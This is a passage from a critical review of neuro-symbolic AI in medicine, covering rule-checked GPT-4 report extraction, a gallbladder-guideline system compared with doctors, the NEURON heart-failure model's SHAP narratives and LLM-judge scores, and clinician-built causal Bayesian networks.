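*Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* (Prenosil and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-designed test. GPT-4 extracted 26 items from each of 206 consecutive reports of prostate cancer scans, and a rule-based expert system checked the items against medical rules and produced the final labels. The team then asked whether each patient qualified for a study, whether the cancer had come back, and what the patient's level of PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer) was. Physicians supplied the reference answers, and an adjudicator who did not know the source of each answer reviewed the disagreements.

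The team scored the first two questions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that were correct with the share of true cases that were flagged.

| | Qualifies for the study (F1) | Cancer has returned (F1) | PSA level correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.63 | 0.95 | 96.6% |
| Physicians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 98.1% |
| GPT-4 with the expert system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

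Most of the gain is on the question about study inclusion, which probably requires combining several criteria, something rule engines do well. On the other two questions, GPT-4 alone was already close to the physicians.

Gorenshtein and colleagues also report that this system blocked 100% of attempts to reveal patients' identities. Prenosil and colleagues had planted two reports that still contained identifying details. The system caught both, but two cases are weak evidence for a safety guarantee.

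### Do gains rise with symbolic authority?

Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude from their medians that systems improve more when the rules can reject answers. The medians are too fragile to support this, because they come from 14 studies split into four groups, and each study's result is a relative gain on its own measure. Relative gains depend heavily on the starting point. Going from 82.6% to 99.5% counts as a gain of 20%, although it removes 97% of the errors. A system that sorts patients' messages by urgency went from an F1 of 0.27 to 0.88, a gain given as 226% in the review's table and 125.6% in its text.

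The 40% for iterative validation matches the midpoint between ProCDS (20.5%) and the prostate system (58.7%). If the reviewers had compared ProCDS with BERT and used the prostate system's result on returning cancer, the midpoint would have been about 7%, below the 9% for structured output. Those choices would be just as arbitrary as the ones they made, so a ranking that flips this easily is not a good guide for design.

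The categories are also hard to apply. Before its retry step, ProCDS is a structured-output system, since the language model writes facts and rules and separate software reasons from them. It scored 99.4% at that stage, so almost all of its success comes from the design that the review ranks lowest. Li and colleagues found something similar when they tested the parts of their system separately. On 240 legal questions that require chaining several rules, the language model K3 scored 84.6% alone and 87.9% with the relevant rules to read. When software did the chaining, accuracy rose to 98.8% without any further checks. Adding restrictions on what the model may write, plus a second reading, gave 97.1%. The gain came from letting software do the inference, while the checks mainly determined which answers to withhold.

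The reviewers' assessment of study quality contradicts itself, so it does not settle how far to trust the individual results. In the text, they rate all 21 studies at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the studies analysed their data, but in the table they rate six at high risk and 15, including ProCDS, at low risk.

### Thirty doctors and a gallbladder guideline

A newer study, *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* (Ekingen and Ucdal, 2026), tested stronger language models in a system for acute cholecystitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2 answer each question separately. Their instructions contain the criteria of the Tokyo Guidelines 2018, an international standard for the disease, and a knowledge graph holds the same guideline as explicit rules. A definite diagnosis, for instance, needs a local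 sign such as tenderness in the upper right abdomen, a sign of wider inflammation such as fever above 38 °C, and a scan finding such as a gallbladder wall at least 4 mm thick. When the models disagree, the system weighs their stated confidence, rejects answers that break the rules and selects an answer.

The system answered 29 of 30 multiple-choice questions correctly (96.7%). Ten general surgeons averaged 82.3%, ten gastroenterologists 78.7% and ten emergency physicians 71.0%. The best surgeon got 28 right.

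The scoring favoured the system. Its rules followed the Tokyo Guidelines, which the panel also used to set the correct answers, and a member of that panel checked the rules for accuracy. The doctors could not look anything up. Ekingen and Ucdal acknowledge this and say the results show that the system adhered better to the guideline, but not that it practised better medicine. Better adherence could still be useful, because in studies they cite, doctors followed the guideline only 45% to 78% of the time. But this kind of scoring cannot detect an outdated guideline, because the answer key would be outdated in the same way.

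In *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support in Multimodal Assessment*, Miladinović, Biscontin and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for a childhood visual impairment that has no agreed diagnostic test, and applied them to 62 children. They reported that the rules found supporting evidence in 54 of the children, but declined to call this accuracy. They also refused to train a rival model on labels from their own rules, because that would be circular.

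It is also unclear how much the rules contributed in the gallbladder study, because Ekingen and Ucdal did not report how the language models scored on their own. The two models chose the same answer on 27 of the 30 questions, and all 27 answers were correct, so each model must have scored at least 90% before any arbitration, with the guideline in its instructions but no rule engine. The rule check rejected two draft answers. One graded a patient as mild despite a white cell count above 18,000, and the other recommended immediate surgery for a patient who was too unstable for it. Catching such serious mistakes is a real benefit, but most of the score came from the language models. The system also got all three questions on gallbladder polyps and similar growths right, although Ekingen and Ucdal list no rules about them.

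Its one error concerned a 58-year-old man with moderate disease, diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. The system recommended early surgery, while the panel preferred to drain the gallbladder first and operate later. The guideline sends low-risk patients to surgery and high-risk patients to drainage, and this man was on the borderline. (Some of the paper's arithmetic is unreliable. It gives 172 errors for the doctors in total, but its figures for the three specialties add up to 204.)

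### What a reasoning trace covers

Ekingen and Ucdal print the system's output for a 72-year-old woman with severe disease. Under severity, it lists four failing organ systems. She needs norepinephrine to keep up her blood pressure, her creatinine is 2.4 against a limit of 2.0, her platelet count is 89,000 against a minimum of 100,000, and she is confused.

This explanation is useful because a doctor can check each value against the chart and each limit against the guideline, and can predict what the system would do if a value were wrong. For example, correcting the creatinine value would not change the grade, because one failing organ system is enough for that grade. A SHAP chart is much less useful for making such predictions.

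But, as with the X-ray rule, the trace does not show how the neural part arrived at its facts. If the language model had misread a white cell count of 19,200 as 9,200, the rules would have accepted "mild disease", and every step of the trace would have been valid. Li and colleagues' central point is that a correct derivation from a wrong premise gives a wrong answer just as convincingly as bad reasoning does.

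Such misreadings may be common. *Can chatGPT-4o reliably standardize PSMA PET/CT and PET/MRI reports* tested GPT-4o alone on prostate scan reports similar to those Prenosil and colleagues used. For PET/CT scans it classified 79.8% of items correctly, but only 57.7% for the local extent of the tumour, while raters found its written rationales highly plausible. A rule engine that started from those classifications would reach many wrong conclusions, each with a flawless trace. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones should read reports better, but the trace would still not show a doctor which readings were wrong.

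Asking the model to check its own reading helps a little, but it may well repeat its mistakes. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, on questions about contracts, DeepSeek read each text twice, and in 252 cases both readings led to the same wrong answer. A further check of the extracted facts against the source caught 63 of these but also rejected 51 correct answers. Marcos, Tzavellos and Nanda, in *Neurosymbolic Clinical Reasoning* (2026), propose that people verify the extracted evidence instead, warning that misread evidence would pass into the rules. Their planned system weighs reasons for and against prescribing the weight-loss drug semaglutide, and can return "undecided". For patient notes, the simplest precaution would be to show the original sentence next to each extracted fact, so the doctor can compare them.

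The trace can also stop before the final answer. The gallbladder system's output ends with a paragraph of "consensus reasoning" that combines the arguments of the two language models. This paragraph is generated text, like any chain-of-thought, though it reads as smoothly as the list of organ failures above it. When the system wrongly recommended early surgery, the guideline rules had not decided the question, and the choice came from the arbitration step. A doctor who reads the whole output as a record of rules would trust the consensus paragraph too much.

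Finally, the trace shows which rule was applied but not the medical reason for it, as with MYCIN's tetracycline rule. It can show that the disease was graded moderate because the white cell count was above 18,000, but not why the limit is 18,000 or what would happen to this patient if the surgeon waited. As Miladinović and colleagues write, a trace "does not, by itself, establish clinical validity of the encoded knowledge".

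### Where the rules fail

The most common failure Gorenshtein and colleagues found, in eight studies, was stored knowledge that lagged behind current evidence. Language models also go out of date, but an outdated rule base is dangerous in a specific way because it keeps enforcing the old rule and rejects drafts that follow the new one. The gallbladder system used a 2018 guideline in late 2025.

Seven studies had trouble matching words in a text to concepts in the symbolic component. In a liver disease system, the phrase "liver gunk" did not match any concept. A language model could probably guess reasonably well what the patient meant, but a rule about a liver condition can't apply until the software has recognised the condition.

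In six studies, the symbolic component failed to catch hallucinations. One system with a knowledge graph still produced the claim "Sepsis caused by exercise". Rules catch only the errors that someone thought to exclude, and no rule excluded this one. Speed and cost were also problems. Systems with a validation loop took between 2 and 88 seconds per query, and one team reported a hundredfold increase in cost.

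How developers obtain the medical knowledge affects how hard it is to maintain. In about a third of the systems, experts wrote it by hand, which took 18 months for the prostate system. The rest used existing terminologies or had a language model extract the knowledge. *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis* (Kim and Wang, 2025) combines extraction with expert review. A language model translates a diagnostic manual into a logic program, which experts can inspect before anyone uses it on a patient. This is much faster than writing rules from scratch. But reviewing a rule is easier than noticing that one is missing, so the clinicians' role shrinks to approving what the language model found in the manual.

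### The case for a strong language model alone

Given these problems, a hospital might prefer to give a strong language model the guideline and leave out the rule engine. The model can handle slang, and updating it may only mean giving it a new document. The 21 reviewed studies provide little evidence against this option, because the models they name are mostly versions of GPT-4, Llama and Qwen from 2024 or earlier. Rules have less room to improve on stronger models. GPT-4 alone already reached 0.95 on cancer recurrence, and the two models in the gallbladder study must each have scored at least 90%.

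Rules can also make a model less accurate. Li and colleagues ran their legal test with five language models and compared the full system with the better of two ways of using each model without it. The system raised accuracy for two models, made no difference for a third and lowered accuracy for the other two. Those two tended to repeat the same misreading, so the software applied correct reasoning to a wrong reading.

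I don't think this settles the question, because the same paper contains the best evidence for keeping the rules. On the medical calculations, using the rule-based system where it gave an answer and the plain model elsewhere scored higher than the plain model alone, by 4.9 points with DeepSeek and 13.9 points with another model, Seed. On the legal questions with a missing link in the chain, the models still did poorly with triple the reasoning effort, whereas software that did the chaining solved nearly all of them. Stronger language models should help the combined systems too, because the weakest step is reading the notes. How much the rules add to the strongest models of late 2026 is still unknown, and a fair test would give the same model the same guideline with and without the rule engine.

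The stronger argument for rules may be that they make the system easier to check. A model that is right 97% of the time is still wrong for three patients in a hundred. A list of extracted values and limits might help a doctor find those patients, whereas the model's own account of its reasoning may not. However, only 12 of the 21 reviewed studies reported any way to audit the output, and the evidence that audits help is weak. In a study of 20 eye patients, clinicians rated one system's traceability at 4.8 out of 5, but that rating doesn't show whether the traces helped them catch mistakes. Gorenshtein and colleagues say future trials still need to measure the effect on clinicians' behaviour.

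## NEURON: a heart failure risk model explained in prose

In the systems above, a language model reads a patient's notes, and medical rules constrain or check the result. Developers also use language models to put another model's prediction into words. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for intensive care patients with acute heart failure, in which the heart suddenly fails to pump enough blood. The system estimates each patient's risk of dying in hospital and writes a short account of the reasons. The paper has two versions, and their results differ considerably.

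### From the patient's record to a risk

The patients come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a hospital in Boston. In the first version, the cohort had 12,841 intensive care stays, and the patient died in hospital in 1,879 of them (15%). NEURON processes each stay in four steps.

1. It takes 18 measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care. They are age, blood tests such as urea (which rises when the kidneys struggle), vital signs, urine output, and whether the patient received each of four drugs that support the heart or the blood pressure. Jun Li and others had earlier narrowed 143 variables down to these.
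2. It looks up the SNOMED CT codes for the patient's hospital admission. The team had already joined all of SNOMED's concepts into a graph through their "is-a" links (acute heart failure is a heart failure, heart failure is a heart disease) and run an algorithm called Node2Vec on it. Node2Vec takes random walks through the graph and gives each concept a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that concepts that turn up near each other get similar lists. NEURON pools the embeddings of the patient's codes into one list of 32 numbers, in which rarer codes weigh more.
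3. It counts how many of the patient's codes fall under each broad category at the top two levels of the hierarchy.
4. It passes all of this to a trained predictor. The team tried four kinds. One is a small neural network like the one in the pneumonia project, and another is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input. The other two, XGBoost (a long series of small decision trees) and a support vector machine (which draws a curved boundary between the two outcomes), are not neural networks at all.

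The ontology is easy to read until step 2, which makes it almost unreadable. A doctor can look up where acute heart failure sits in SNOMED, but none of the 32 numbers has a medical meaning on its own. The category counts in step 3 are still readable.

### Dividing the risk among the features

NEURON then uses SHAP to work out how much each input contributed. If F is the set of all features and f(S) is the model's expected output when it knows only the features in S, the contribution of feature i is

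φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)], summed over every S that leaves out i.

The first bracket is a weight that makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the features could be added. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model gives an average patient a 15% risk of death. The predicted risk is 25% if the model is told only that the patient's urea is high, 30% if it is told only that the patient is on norepinephrine, and 45% if it is told both. Urea adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 12.5. Norepinephrine adds 15 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 17.5. The two values add up to 30, the difference between this patient's risk and the average patient's.

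With 18 measurements there are 262,144 combinations to average over, before counting the ontology features. A shortcut gives exact values for decision trees, but for the other three predictors the software has to estimate them by sampling. The results can be unstable. In the first version, adding slight noise to a patient's data changed which features ranked as most important. The overlap between the old and new lists averaged 0.237, where 1 means identical, which is about two shared features in a top five.

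Some systems described as narrating SHAP values don't compute them properly. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* (Wang, Jian and Wu, 2026) describes a similar pipeline for pain after surgery, in which the language model also takes no part in the prediction. The pipeline shuffles one feature at a time and records the change in the output. In the invented example, removing one feature at a time gives 15 points to urea and 20 to norepinephrine, which adds up to 35 when the actual rise was 30. A narrative written from such numbers can overstate what each feature did, however well the language model writes.

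### Two versions of the results

The team measured prediction by AUC, which runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 and was also used to score the pneumonia models. The AUC ranges below cover the four predictors. The explanation scores run from 0 to 1.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, 18 measurements only | 0.74–0.77 | 0.71–0.74 |
| AUC, ontology features added | 0.84–0.88 | 0.74–0.77 |
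| Overall explanation score, narrative | 0.849 | 0.807 |
| Overall explanation score, SHAP | 0.504 | 0.558 |
| Faithfulness score, narrative | 0.868 | 0.761 |
| Faithfulness score, SHAP | 0.511 | 0.753 |

The ontology seemed to add about 0.10 to the AUC in the first version, but it adds about 0.03 in the current one. The most likely reason is that the first version split the data by intensive care stay, so some patients appeared in both the training and test sets, with an overlap of 38.4%. In the current version, each patient appears in only one set.

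Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledged the overlap in the first version but argued that the comparison between models was still valid, because all the models faced the same stays. That argument only works if the overlap helps every model equally, and it probably helped the ontology models more. The SNOMED features describe a whole hospital admission, so a patient who entered intensive care twice during one admission appears twice with identical ontology numbers and the same outcome. A flexible model can memorise that. Consistent with this, the move to the current version cost the plain models about 0.03 and the ontology models about 0.10. (The first version reported that a split by patient lowered AUC by only 0.01 to 0.06, so something else probably changed as well.)

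Even the remaining 0.03 is uncertain. MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes are billing codes, which coders assign after discharge. If NEURON's SNOMED codes derive from them, the ontology features include diagnoses that nobody had made in the first 24 hours, and the system would lose some of its advantage at the bedside.

The predictors also miss most of the patients who die. In the first version, the best of them identified 40% of the deaths, and this figure is still low in the current version. Their accuracy is 88% to 90%, but a program that predicted survival for everyone would be right about 85% of the time.

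### From attributions to a paragraph

To write the explanation, NEURON ranks the features by the size of their SHAP values and marks each as raising or lowering the risk. Python code uses this ranking to write part of the text in advance, including each feature's value and effect, so the language model has fewer chances to make things up. The system also retrieves the patient's SNOMED concepts, the clinical notes from the stay and a table of normal limits that the team compiled by hand from published papers. The language model, qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, uses all of this to write five sections and a closing summary.

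In the team's example, the summary mentions "markedly elevated blood urea nitrogen and severely reduced oxygen saturation", confirms acute on chronic heart failure, and notes that the patient has cancer and has been vomiting blood. It recommends close monitoring of the kidneys and prompt treatment of low oxygen. An intensive care doctor would find most of this sensible, and it is far easier to read than a bar chart.

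The narrative is a much less complete account of the prediction. NEURON collapses the 32 embedding numbers into one "driver" because nobody can translate them into medical terms. In the first version, with XGBoost, the embeddings alone raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.84, and adding the category counts raised it to 0.88. The part of the symbolic component that raised the AUC most was therefore the part the narrative could explain least. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings improve accuracy but not clarity, which is awkward for a design promoted as using medical knowledge to make the model easier to understand.

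The team also instructs the language model not to mention "SHAP, attribution, coefficients, or internal mechanics". This spares doctors jargon they may well not want, but it also rules out any warning that the ranking is an estimate, or that a slightly different blood pressure reading might have produced a different one. In the first version, repeated narratives for the same patient mentioned almost exactly the same features (a similarity of 0.999), presumably because the code had already fixed the list. Repeated SHAP runs agreed less well, at 0.777, so the narratives look more stable than the SHAP results behind them.

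The clinical notes cause another problem because they go to the language model but not to the predictor. The vomiting of blood could have affected the predicted risk only through a diagnosis code, and a doctor can't tell from the summary whether it did. The summary puts the evidence behind the prediction in the same sentence as evidence that merely fits it, much like the "consensus reasoning" at the end of the gallbladder system's output.

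The table of limits has its own faults. It counts systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure readings, as severely low at 80 or below. Yet the average "systolic" pressure in the first version's training data was 74, which would make the typical patient severely hypotensive. The column may be mislabelled, since 74 would be normal for mean arterial pressure, a different measurement. The limit for urine output is in millilitres per kilogram per hour, but weight is not among the 18 measurements. A clinician reading the table would probably catch both problems in a few minutes, which is a reason to have clinicians check such knowledge even when it comes from good papers.

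The language model also invents information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave it strict rules and five sources of evidence, but the narratives still contained information that could not have come from the input. Any change to the prompt also altered the text considerably. A smaller model, gemma3 with 4 billion weights, sometimes wrote that patients were receiving dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed that they were not. Larger models did better, and the strongest models of late 2026 would presumably do better still, but they would not recover the information that the pipeline discards before the language model starts writing.

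### Who rated the explanations

The explanation scores that the paper calls "human-aligned" came from an LLM judge, a language model used in place of human raters. The judge was gpt-oss:20b, an open model from OpenAI, and it rated each explanation for faithfulness, plausibility, usefulness and help with making sense of the case. The team sensibly used different models for writing and judging, turned the SHAP output into text before the judge rated it, and averaged 30 runs. The repeated runs show how much the software's scores vary, but not how much doctors' ratings would vary.

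The usefulness score, for instance, is the judge's opinion on whether an explanation would help somebody understand, anticipate or act on a prediction, but nobody tried to anticipate one. The team could have tested clinicians' understanding by raising a patient's urea and asking them what the model would predict, or by showing them a wrong prediction and seeing whether they noticed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan a survey-based study with clinicians next.

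The judge's faithfulness scores also seem too high. In the first version, a mechanical check found that the narrative reported an average of 61% of the required items with the right name, value and direction, while the judge gave the same kind of narrative 0.868 for faithfulness. In the current version, the narrative and the SHAP text score almost the same on faithfulness, 0.761 and 0.753, so nearly all of the narrative's advantage must come from seeming more plausible, useful and coherent. Good prose would be expected to have that effect whatever produced the prediction.

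Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that LLM judges often agree moderately or strongly with experts, though this varies a lot between tasks. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate explanations from SHAP and four other methods, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.693. They still don't treat such ratings as a substitute for human ones, and they asked the model to rate as a developer, data scientist, manager and end user, but not as a doctor.

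LLM judges are known to favour long answers and fluent but weak reasoning, which matters a great deal for NEURON. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) gives an example with short patient stories written by language models. Two clinical experts rated the stories less clear when the model wrote freely (2.30) than when it followed a detailed specification (2.88), but three LLM judges rated the freely written stories slightly clearer. Those judges were considerably stronger models than the one NEURON used.

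Clinicians may not share a single opinion for an LLM judge to match. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also used MIMIC data and had an LLM judge compare prose explanations. Four clinicians repeated the comparison and preferred the same method overall, but on individual cases their agreement with the judge and with each other was close to zero. An average score from an LLM judge can therefore match clinicians' overall preference and still be useless for deciding whether the explanation of one patient's risk is good.

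*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) had language models use explanatory narratives to complete tasks instead of rating them. The narratives put SHAP values into words, as NEURON's do, but they explained forecasts of household electricity use. In the first task, the models judged how far off a forecast was likely to be. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data, SHAP values and accuracy statistics, and 39.2% of the time with a narrative added, a difference well within chance. The narratives did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. On unusual inputs, where the forecast was unreliable, they made the models less likely to flag the problem. The experiment tested only language models, so it can't show what doctors would do, but it does show that LLM judges can rate prose highly even when it doesn't help an LLM do a task.

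### What clinicians make of SHAP

The case for a narrative depends on clinicians struggling with raw SHAP output, and some certainly do. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a planned tool that would use scans to spot cachexia, a dangerous wasting of muscle and fat, early in patients with lung cancer. They showed each clinician a SHAP display for an imaginary patient, with the features that had weighed most in the decision and their percentages. The features were measurements of body parts, such as the pancreas, the iliopsoas muscle in the hip and the fat on the torso.

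Seven of the 13 clinicians considered an explanation essential, and seven said they were familiar with the features. But ten said they could not use the display to judge whether the tool was right. The two who said they could were both in nuclear medicine, where doctors read such scans. One clinician who had claimed to know the features said, "I recognize the name, but I don't know how they can be used". The doctors who meet the patients could not use the explanation, and nuclear medicine doctors suspected that their colleagues read only the conclusion of a report anyway.

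The main problem here was unfamiliar variables, more than the format. An oncologist who doesn't know what a shrinking iliopsoas implies would learn little more from a sentence about it than from a bar. Charts do better where doctors already know the variables. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a set of interviews with cardiovascular professionals, most liked SHAP charts once somebody had explained SHAP values. They also asked for normal ranges, which NEURON's table of limits tries to provide. One was pleased that a familiar heart failure marker came out on top, as expected, but this shows only that the ranking seemed plausible to them.

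Prose seems to help some readers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises earlier work on the XAIStories system, in which general users found narratives more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. Their objective understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly. This is the best evidence for NEURON's approach, but the readers were not clinicians, and the narratives did not affect how often their decisions matched the AI's.

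Studies with medical readers have mostly measured acceptance, trust or preference. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted a system's advice more often with a clinical explanation than with SHAP or the result alone. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists said that prose reports made from SHAP values raised their trust in a heart rhythm model. Neither finding shows that the clinicians could tell good advice from bad. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, a 2024 experiment with medical students and members of the public, found that people's apparent preference for one method over SHAP came largely from its text format.

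### "Is a" does not mean "causes"

Chandrasekaran and colleagues hope that an ontology will ground the explanation in medical knowledge. NEURON's graph uses only the hierarchy of "is-a" links in SNOMED CT, which also contains some other links, such as "due to" and "causative agent". An "is-a" link can record that acute heart failure is a kind of heart failure, so whatever is true of all heart failure is also true of the acute kind. It doesn't tell a doctor what causes heart failure, what it does to the kidneys, or what would happen if the treatment changed.

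In the first version's cohort, 688 of the 2,209 patients who received norepinephrine died (31%), compared with 15% of the whole cohort. A model can therefore correctly treat the drug as a sign of high risk. But doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose blood pressure has collapsed, so those who receive it are among the sickest, and the drug may well be keeping some of them alive. This is the asthma pattern in reverse, with a treatment that looks harmful because of who receives it. Doctors will usually recognize this. The ontology can't help, because classifying norepinephrine as a kind of drug doesn't connect low blood pressure to the decision to prescribe it.

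The narrative nevertheless ends with advice, under the heading "Actionable themes", and advice is a claim about what will happen if somebody acts. The recommendation to treat low oxygen promptly is good medicine, but it came from the language model's general medical knowledge or from the notes, not from the predictor or the hierarchy. The risk score would have been the same if low oxygen were only a marker of illness. For the advice to follow from the knowledge built into NEURON, somebody would have to add causal arrows from oxygen, kidney function and treatment to death, and specify how strong each one is.

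## Causal models that clinicians build and correct

Clinicians can supply those arrows and strengths themselves, usually in a causal Bayesian network, which consists of probability tables and arrows that each stand for a direct cause. The network is a human-in-the-loop causal model if clinicians write its variables, arrows or probabilities and can change them later. Building one takes clinicians a lot of time, and the doctors who later use it may not find it easy to read.

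### From a doctor's knowledge to a network

A team building a causal model has to choose the variables, draw the arrows between them, fill in the probability tables and test the result on cases. For the network in *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support*, 16 clinical experts did the first three steps in separate rounds on a web tool. They first considered a patient scenario and sorted the relevant factors into risk factors, signs and symptoms, and "judgment factors", a term the developers used instead of "diagnosis" because they thought it unrealistic for such a tool to reach one. The experts then linked the factors and finally supplied the probabilities.

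Most doctors have never used a Bayesian network, so a modeller usually works with them and turns what they say into arrows from causes to effects. *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* (Mascaro, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this in early 2020, when no large public datasets of COVID-19 patients existed. The networks include variables that nobody observes directly, such as fluid leaking from the smallest blood vessels in the lungs, which has three direct causes and two direct effects in the model. They come with a dictionary that defines the variables and arrows and cites selected research for them. A doctor who doubts an arrow can therefore find out why it is there, whereas MYCIN had nothing like this for its tetracycline rule.

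The tables grow quickly as parents are added. If the leak and its three parents are each present or absent, the table needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of the parents. With ten parents it would need 1,024. *A Bayesian Network Decision Support Tool for Low Back Pain* describes supplying these probabilities as the step where experts are likely to be least comfortable, because doctors almost never state such numbers in practice. Some teams ask several experts for a lowest, a highest and a best estimate and combine the answers. Mascaro and colleagues mostly postponed supplying the numbers, taking the arrows and rough indications of strength from experts and leaving the exact probabilities to come from patient records.

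It seems sensible for clinicians to draw the arrows in a causal model and for the numbers to be estimated from patient records, because records often don't show which way an arrow should point. But the estimates are only as good as the records, and carefully drawn arrows can't make up for missing information about why some patients received a treatment and others didn't.

In the last step, the back pain team ran its network on fictitious patients with ordinary back pain, inflammatory disease or signs of serious disease. The network's inferences were much as clinicians would expect. A check like this catches slips and absurd probabilities, but not a false belief that all the clinicians share.

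### One patient worked by hand

A small example network, with invented numbers, describes patients who arrive at hospital short of breath. One arrow runs from a previous heart attack to heart failure. Others run from heart failure to swollen ankles and to a raised level of BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. Of the breathless patients who have had a heart attack, 20% have heart failure.

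| Finding | Probability with heart failure | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Swollen ankles | 60% | 20% |
| Raised BNP | 90% | 15% |

Of 1,000 such patients, 200 have heart failure. Swollen ankles occur in 120 of those 200 and in 160 of the other 800. Of the 280 patients with swollen ankles, 120 have heart failure, so the finding raises the probability of heart failure from 20% to 43%. BNP is raised in 108 of those 120 and in 24 of the other 160. Of the 132 patients with both findings, 108 (82%) have heart failure.

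The tables also show that the raised BNP increased the odds of heart failure more than the swollen ankles did. Raised BNP is six times as likely with heart failure as without it, and swollen ankles are three times as likely. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 3 and by 6 gives 4.5 to 1, which is 82% again. If BNP had been normal, the probability would have been only 8%. INSITE gave anaesthetists explanations along these lines, and they are faithful because they come from the same numbers that produced the answer.

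Now suppose a cardiologist notices that the patient takes a blood pressure drug that can make ankles swell. The network has no variable for the drug, so the cardiologist adds one, with an arrow to swollen ankles. The cardiologist estimates that, among patients on the drug, ankles swell in 75% of those with heart failure and 50% of those without. Swelling is now only one and a half times as likely with heart failure as without it, and the probability of heart failure falls to 69%. The explanation also changes, because the swelling is now weaker evidence.

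A network with a wrong arrow can give a misleading explanation that looks just as precise as a correct one. If the arrow ran from swollen ankles to heart failure, the network would, with suitable tables, fit the 1,000 patients equally well. Before the blood test, it would still give a 43% probability of heart failure for a patient with swollen ankles. But it would also wrongly predict that compression stockings, by removing the swelling, would cut that probability to 11%, the rate among patients without swollen ankles. Any cardiologist would spot this mistake, but a reversed arrow between two immune signals would be much harder to notice.

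### What it costs to ask experts

The COVID-19 networks took 126 hours of meetings with 35 experts. In *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network*, Cypko, Salim and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier network of 94 variables that took 40 hours of teamwork, and say that a network with more than 1,000 variables can take two to three years. Hospitals are unlikely to spend this much time on every condition they treat.

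Experts also disagree, though perhaps less than one might fear. Mascaro and colleagues found that experts largely agreed on what was established at the time, except on immune processes. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of these experts had little direct experience of treating COVID-19 and were interpreting the same fast-growing literature. Groups are also known to defer to the most senior person or settle on the first number somebody mentions. Collecting each person's opinion before the discussion and using a moderator both help. Mascaro and colleagues also met experts individually, including new ones, to check what the groups had produced.

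A causal graph shows exactly where two experts disagree. If one includes an arrow that the other leaves out, the modeller can run both versions and see whether the advice for a given patient changes. Often it doesn't, and the experts can settle the disagreement later.

A finished network still takes work to maintain, because medical knowledge changes. Mascaro and colleagues argue that updating is fairly easy, since new knowledge usually affects only a few identifiable parts of the network. But corrections to CASNET could spoil diagnoses that had been right, which suggests some caution.

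### A language model that suggests the next variable

Cypko and colleagues tried to reduce the work by giving clinicians a language model as an assistant. The task was to build a network for N-staging, which means working out how far cancer of the larynx has spread to the lymph nodes.

They began with a template that sorts variables into four types. Context variables, such as age, are facts the user enters. Latent variables are states of the body that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a lymph node contains cancer. Evidence variables are symptoms and test results, and decision variables are clinical choices. The template also limits which types can have arrows pointing to which others. For example, test results normally have arrows leading to them but none leading out, because the disease causes the result.

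To extend the network, a clinician clicks on a variable, chooses whether to add a parent, a child or a sibling, and picks the kind of medical relationship. The software writes a request, which the clinician can edit. It then searches guidelines and textbooks on laryngeal cancer, retrieves the ten passages that match best and keeps the five most relevant. The language model Mixtral 8x7B uses these passages to suggest new variables and gives a reason for each. The clinician adds the ones that seem right, or changes the request and tries again.

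Four clinicians who specialise in staging head and neck cancer each had an hour with the tool, including ten minutes of video tutorials. Their networks had between 9 and 14 variables. All four networks included the size, number and location of the affected lymph nodes and the tests that detect them, such as CT scans and biopsies.

The largest network contained invalid causal arrows and relationships of the wrong kind. Some of the errors came from the language model, which occasionally strayed from the template. Others came from the experienced clinicians, who confidently changed its suggestions by hand and sometimes got the causes wrong. The less experienced clinicians rarely changed anything, and their networks were mostly correct. They may simply have accepted what the model offered, which worked here because most of the suggestions were sound, but would also let bad suggestions through.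 Four people are too few to say much, but knowing a disease well evidently doesn't guarantee being able to draw it as a causal graph.

It is hard to tell how much the clinicians rejected, because Cypko and colleagues report manual changes only on a relative seven-point scale. Most of their other scores describe the software. Its search put the relevant passage in the top five results for 90% of test questions, which GPT-4 had written. Its answers scored above 0.9 for "faithfulness", which measures agreement with the retrieved passages but doesn't measure how the model arrived at a suggestion. The clinicians rated their workload at 2 out of 7.

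These scores don't show that the networks were good. Cypko and colleagues found that the networks matched part of an existing expert network to varying degrees, but did not test them on patients. No one built a network without the language model for comparison, so the claim that it saves time rests on the clinicians' impressions. All four clinicians finished within an hour, but the session was only an hour long, and two of them lost up to 20 minutes to clinical calls.

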